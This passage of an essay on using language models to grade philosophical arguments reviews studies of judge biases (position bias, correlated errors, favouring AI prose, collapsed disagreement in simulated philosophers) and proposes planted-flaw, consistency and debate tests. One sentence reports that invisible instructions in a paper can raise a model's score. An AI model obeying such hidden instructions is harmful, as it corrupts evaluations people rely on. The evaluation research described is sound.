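The evaluator doesn't need to compare every pair, because the Bradley-Terry model can estimate a full ranking from some of them. It gives each text *i* a positive strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose three replies about teletransportation, X, Y and Z, go to a large group of judges. Y beats Z in 30 of 40 comparisons, and X beats Y in 20 of 30. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set Z's strength to 1. Y's strength must then be 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and X's must be twice that, or 6. The model predicts that X would beat Z with probability 6/7, or about 86%, although no judge compared the two.

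The formula assumes that quality lies on a single scale. Judges might prefer reply X to Y for its rigour, Y to Z for its clarity, and Z to X because it is more fun to read. If they made each of these choices 80% of the time, the formula would give all three replies the same strength and predict a 50% chance of winning for each reply in every comparison. An evaluator who saw only the ranking would miss these clear preferences. Checking the formula's predictions against the original comparisons would reveal them.

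*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used this method to test 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Crowdworkers had already compared 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. For each pair, they said which argument was better logically, rhetorically and dialectically, or called it a tie. The models answered the same questions.

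The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworker 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the first argument. Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B, but also 0.41 to 0.44 for always choosing the first argument and 0.29 for answering at random. Under the standard formula, a judge that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of exactly 0. The 0.493 therefore makes the model look better than it was, and it isn't comparable with the 0.17 for journal referees.

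The rankings are better evidence that the model had learned something. Llama-70B's Bradley-Terry scores correlated at 0.47 with the human scores, compared with 0.10 for always choosing the first argument. The correlation was almost the same for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The model may have been equally good at judging all three, or its scores for all three may reflect a single overall judgment.

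Two models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, tended to choose whichever argument came second. They still matched the crowdworkers on 39% to 45% of pairs, but their rankings were essentially unrelated to the human ones. A model could also be consistent and still rank arguments poorly. Mistral-7B's answers were identical across three separate runs, yet its ranking never correlated above 0.23 with the human ranking.

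These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how well a second person would have done. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on philosophical critiques, GPT-5 ranked objections far better than chance but agreed with the main rater less than the other people did.

### When the judges agree

As with human graders, taking a vote among ten models is better than asking one only if the models make different mistakes.

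Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides, using pairs of responses for which they already had trusted answers. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel used five small models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

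Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong about 0.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but 4.8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The errors of three Google models had a lower correlation, 0.42.

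On a second dataset, the same three models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Philosophical questions are probably more like this dataset, where the judges are often wrong and tend to be wrong together. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones made the errors more varied, but this didn't make up for the weaker models' extra mistakes, and on the first dataset the mixed panel did slightly worse than the three leading models alone.

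Model judges can also agree on an answer that people reject. In the 2025 Touché competition, AI systems debated a simulated user, and official annotators marked whether each reply was suitably informative, well supported, relevant and clear. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compared these marks with scores from six Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The models mostly agreed with each other, especially when they came from the same company. For example, the scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average correlation of 0.84.

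The six models agreed least with the official marks on whether replies were well supported. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge approves most of the good replies and few of the bad ones. The models scored between 0.21 and 0.29. The organisers' baseline scored 0.38, but its results had the same pattern as approving every reply.

In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is round, and the system was supposed to argue back. It replied that photographs might not be conclusive, but that measurements and the positions of the stars also showed that the Earth is round. The annotators failed this reply on all four criteria because it took the user's side, but all six models passed it on all four. The reply was sensible, clearly written and factually correct, so a judge that didn't track which side each party was on would find little wrong with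 it.

A model judge could easily make this mistake in philosophy. For example, it might give a high mark to the argument from two copies when Ben uses it against Ada's amended rule.

The official marks can be disputed. Miyaguchi and Johnston point out that "quality" could cover accuracy, evidence, valid reasoning or usefulness, so the vague criterion may explain some of the disagreement. But the flat-Earth case doesn't depend on any subtle reading.

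### A taste for AI prose

A model judge might also prefer writing that resembles its own. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested this with one-page research proposals. For each of eight projects, a human researcher, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one proposal. Four physicists and two newer models then scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

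| Reviewer | AI-written proposals | Human-written proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The models gave the human proposals about the same marks as the physicists did but scored the AI proposals nearly a point higher, so the models weren't just generous. Both models correctly identified every proposal as human or AI, while the physicists correctly identified 72% of the human proposals and 79% of the AI ones. Asking a model to score the proposals before guessing who wrote them made no real difference.

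Both models gave their highest average score to ChatGPT's proposals, not to those from their own company's product. The gap was largest for clarity and planning of resources (1.1 to 1.2 points) and smaller for choice of methods and feasibility (0.6 to 0.8 points). We would expect this pattern if the models were rewarding tidy headings and long lists of tools, which are weak evidence that a project would work.

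The models may have been right and the physicists wrong. The rubric asked for a "clear, logical sequence of steps", which AI proposals tend to have. The physicists also often disagreed with each other, and there were only eight human proposals. The researchers didn't carry out the 32 proposals, so we can't check whose marks were better.

An evaluator can test whether a model judge rewards style by having a model rewrite human essays in its own prose without changing the arguments. If philosophers confirm that the arguments are the same but the judge's marks rise by a point, the judge is rewarding style. The reverse test, in which people rewrite AI essays, is slower but just as useful. Without such tests, a philosopher's unusually written essay could be marked below an essay with a duller argument in familiar AI prose.

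### As good as a second reviewer?

The best case for model judges comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to review working papers in economics and social science. In *Just Ask the Model* (2026), Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro, along with the human reviewers' rubric. The model got one prompt per paper and no other help.

The rank correlation between two human reviewers' overall ratings was 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the average human rating was 0.52, but that comparison favours the model because an average contains less noise than one person's rating. Klotzbücher and colleagues corrected for this and got 0.44, so on this measure the model agreed with a reviewer about as well as another reviewer would. The sample was small, and the true figures could easily be 0.2 higher or lower.

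The model looks worse on the ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the ratings as well as their order. It was 0.57 between human reviewers and 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and their average. The model pulled very high and very low ratings towards the middle. Some of that is sensible, because a judge who is unsure about a paper should keep its estimate near the average. But pulling every rating in by the same proportion wouldn't lower the correlation. The low figure suggests that some of the model's biggest misses were on papers that reviewers thought were exceptionally good or bad, which may be the ones an evaluator of philosophy most wants to find.

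GPT-5 Pro's written comments were also uneven. On some papers it raised nearly all the problems the experts had agreed on, but on others it missed important ones. Another model decided whether its comments matched the experts', so this comparison depends partly on a model judge.

This result is compatible with the one from physics. Many of the Unjournal papers were written before chatbots could have produced them, so a preference for AI prose would hardly have shown up. A model can be a decent second reviewer of human work and still grade unfairly when human work competes with AI work.

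### Simulated philosophers

A developer who can't afford a panel of 15 philosophers might ask a model to play all 15. For example, the developer could ask the model to answer as a philosopher of biology with a doctorate from Toronto. Social scientists call the resulting answers a silicon sample.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well models can answer as particular philosophers. They collected the profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms, interests and education, along with 5,281 of their answers to the 2020 PhilPapers questions. They then had seven models answer as each philosopher, scored the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and calculated how much the scores varied on each question.

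The real philosophers' answers had an average variance of 0.062, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers (0.026 to 0.043). On the project's website, Shi and Haupt report slightly different calculations, which give a ratio of 1.8 to 3.6. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it was playing.

The models also exaggerated how much a philosopher's specialism predicts their views. On average, they made specialists in ancient philosophy 69 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the 277 real philosophers the difference was about 2 points, but that figure rests on fewer than five specialists. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers the difference was 26 points, so the models had the direction right but made the effect about 2.6 times too large.

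Another stereotype is relevant to teletransportation. Four of the models portrayed philosophers of biology as about 43 points more likely than others to hold that a person is a biological organism, as Ben does. The difference in the sample was 11 points, again with very few specialists, and the full survey found no significant effect. A developer who asked one of these models to mark Ada's essay "as a philosopher of biology" might get a mark that only reflects Ben's view.

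Some stereotypes are accurate. In the full survey, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, 61 percentage points more than other philosophers. GPT-5.1 predicted a strong link between this specialty and theism.

Part of the collapse may have occurred because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of specialists and 40% of other philosophers accept a view. Its most probable answer is "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else, so its answers show a difference of 100 points when the real one is 20. Asking for percentages or sampling many answers might help, and Shi and Haupt suggest testing the effect of sampling. But a developer who asks a simulated philosopher for one grade has the same problem.

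After Shi and Haupt trained one of the smaller models on answers from the 2009 survey, it was better at reproducing which opinions go together, but its answers to each question became more uniform. Simulated discussion may not restore the missing disagreement either, judging by the finding in the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026).

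*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the panel, but they did systematically worse where the economists were divided.

Models also give similar answers when they aren't asked to play a part. The philosopher David Freeborn gave several of them the 2020 survey and found that they often agreed on questions that divide philosophers, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*. They tended to favour vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat. Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, since they can shift with the prompt or under pressure from a user. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test, asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions", wording that can invite a model to play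 a part. Even so, an evaluator who wants graders from rival schools of philosophy shouldn't assume that using models from different companies will provide them.

### What happens to unusual views

A judge that understates disagreement will tend to mark down serious work with few supporters. Suppose an essay defends the view that personal identity is a further fact, over and above facts about bodies and minds. Of 100 philosophers, 15 give it 95 and the other 85 give it 50, for an average of about 57. A second essay, which carefully repeats familiar points, gets 55 from everybody, so its average is slightly lower.

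The first essay wins on the real marks, and the evaluator can see that some readers were very enthusiastic about it. Suppose a model instead treats all 100 philosophers as copies of the typical one. It gives the first essay 50 and the second 55, so the second wins and the evaluator can't see that anyone was enthusiastic about the first. If a developer uses this judge to pick the best of 16 drafts, the unusual draft will lose every time. Training on the judge's choices would make such drafts rarer.

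The judge might also count an unpopular premise as a mistake. Few philosophers accept the further-fact view, so a model could mark the essay down for relying on a false premise, even if the essay's purpose is to argue for that premise. Most philosophers have thought about personal identity for longer than most essay writers, so their rejection of a view is some evidence against it. But a user can get that evidence from the survey, and the grade is supposed to measure whether the essay adds anything to it.

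Asking the model to mark the essay again as a supporter of the view might help, but it could play a caricature who approves of any essay that agrees with the view. It is safer to have a few real supporters and opponents mark a sample of essays, then check whether the model's errors are larger for unpopular conclusions.

### Planting flaws

All these comparisons use human opinions as the standard, and philosophers' opinions of each other's work are not very reliable. An evaluator can avoid this problem by planting flaws in good arguments, as when testing human graders.

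An evaluator could, for example, add the words "as long as there is only one copy" to the opening rule of the argument from two copies and leave the rest unchanged. Each step still sounds familiar, but the argument fails because the rule no longer covers a case with two copies. A judge that gives both versions the same mark hasn't followed the reasoning.

The evaluator also needs to reword some arguments without weakening them, just as a test of users needs to include some sound arguments. If the judge lowers its mark as often for these as for the arguments the evaluator has broken, it is responding only to the editing, not to the flaws.

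It is important that people plant at least some of the flaws, because a model that plants them all may leave out the kinds of mistake that models tend not to notice. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the judge will often miss the same kinds. Real mistakes are even better than planted ones. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and Abernethy in which even the strongest reasoning models found only a small fraction of the confirmed critical errors in manuscripts. Newer models may do much better, but an evaluator would have to test them.

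Evaluators can also use planted flaws to decide how to combine several judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share, before choosing a voting rule. When they tried this on eight datasets of factual claims, the chosen rule was an ordinary majority vote every time. The main benefit may therefore be knowing how much to trust the vote.

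A judge could pass all these tests and still be bad at weighing premises. The evaluator can use logic to confirm that the altered argument is invalid, but can't knowingly plant a false premise about whether survival could depend on a second press of the button, because nobody knows which premises about that are false.

### The same argument in other words

Consistency tests don't require an answer key. The simplest is to swap the order of two arguments. If a judge picks the first argument in both orders, its verdict depends on position, and the evaluator should record a tie. This test would have revealed the position bias in Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B.

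Another test reverses the question. An evaluator asks the judge how likely it is that an objection refutes Ada's rule and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is that the rule survives the objection. The answers should add up to 100%. If the judge gives 80% and 60%, its answers are biased towards whatever the question suggests. The evaluator can also vary the prompt by attributing the same argument to a professor or a first-year student, or by asking for a "critical" or a "fair" review. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite evidence that subtle changes of this kind systematically shift models' outputs, and that invisible instructions in a paper can raise the score a model gives it.

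Consistency tests can catch a bad judge, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that gives every essay 50 would pass, as would one that always prefers the longer essay. Evaluators should therefore also test whether the judge detects planted flaws, which neither of these judges would do.

### Debates with a known winner

A single judge may miss a flaw that an opponent would point out. In debate, a method from AI safety research, two models argue for different answers and a judge, often less capable or less informed than the models, picks a winner. Researchers test the method on questions whose answers they already know.

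In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the best-known experiment of this kind. The debaters had read a story and debated a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging because in the experiments on conspiracy theories, one persuasive model with no opponent could move people in either direction.

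Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed.

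Most philosophical disputes are of this last kind. Ada and Ben have no hidden story to quote from, and a judge who has read their arguments already has nearly everything they have. A debater can still draw the judge's attention to the step where "remember" changes its meaning. That may be valuable, but a skilled opponent can also make a sound step look suspicious. The judge must also keep track of who is defending what, and all six models failed to do this in the flat-Earth debate.

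An evaluator could test whether debate helps a judge by holding debates about planted flaws. One model argues that a philosophical argument contains a broken step, and another argues that it doesn't. The evaluator knows which model is right and can compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate. If debate raises accuracy from 65% to 85%, that is a good reason to use debate to find equivocations and invalid steps in new essays.

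Success in the test would be a much weaker reason to trust the judge on whether the traveller survives. The correct side can always win the test by showing the judge the broken step, but in the dispute over the second press of the button, each debater may reason perfectly from premises that the other rejects. The judge then has to decide which premise is more plausible, and a record of spotting broken steps doesn't show that it can judge plausibility any better than Ada or Ben.
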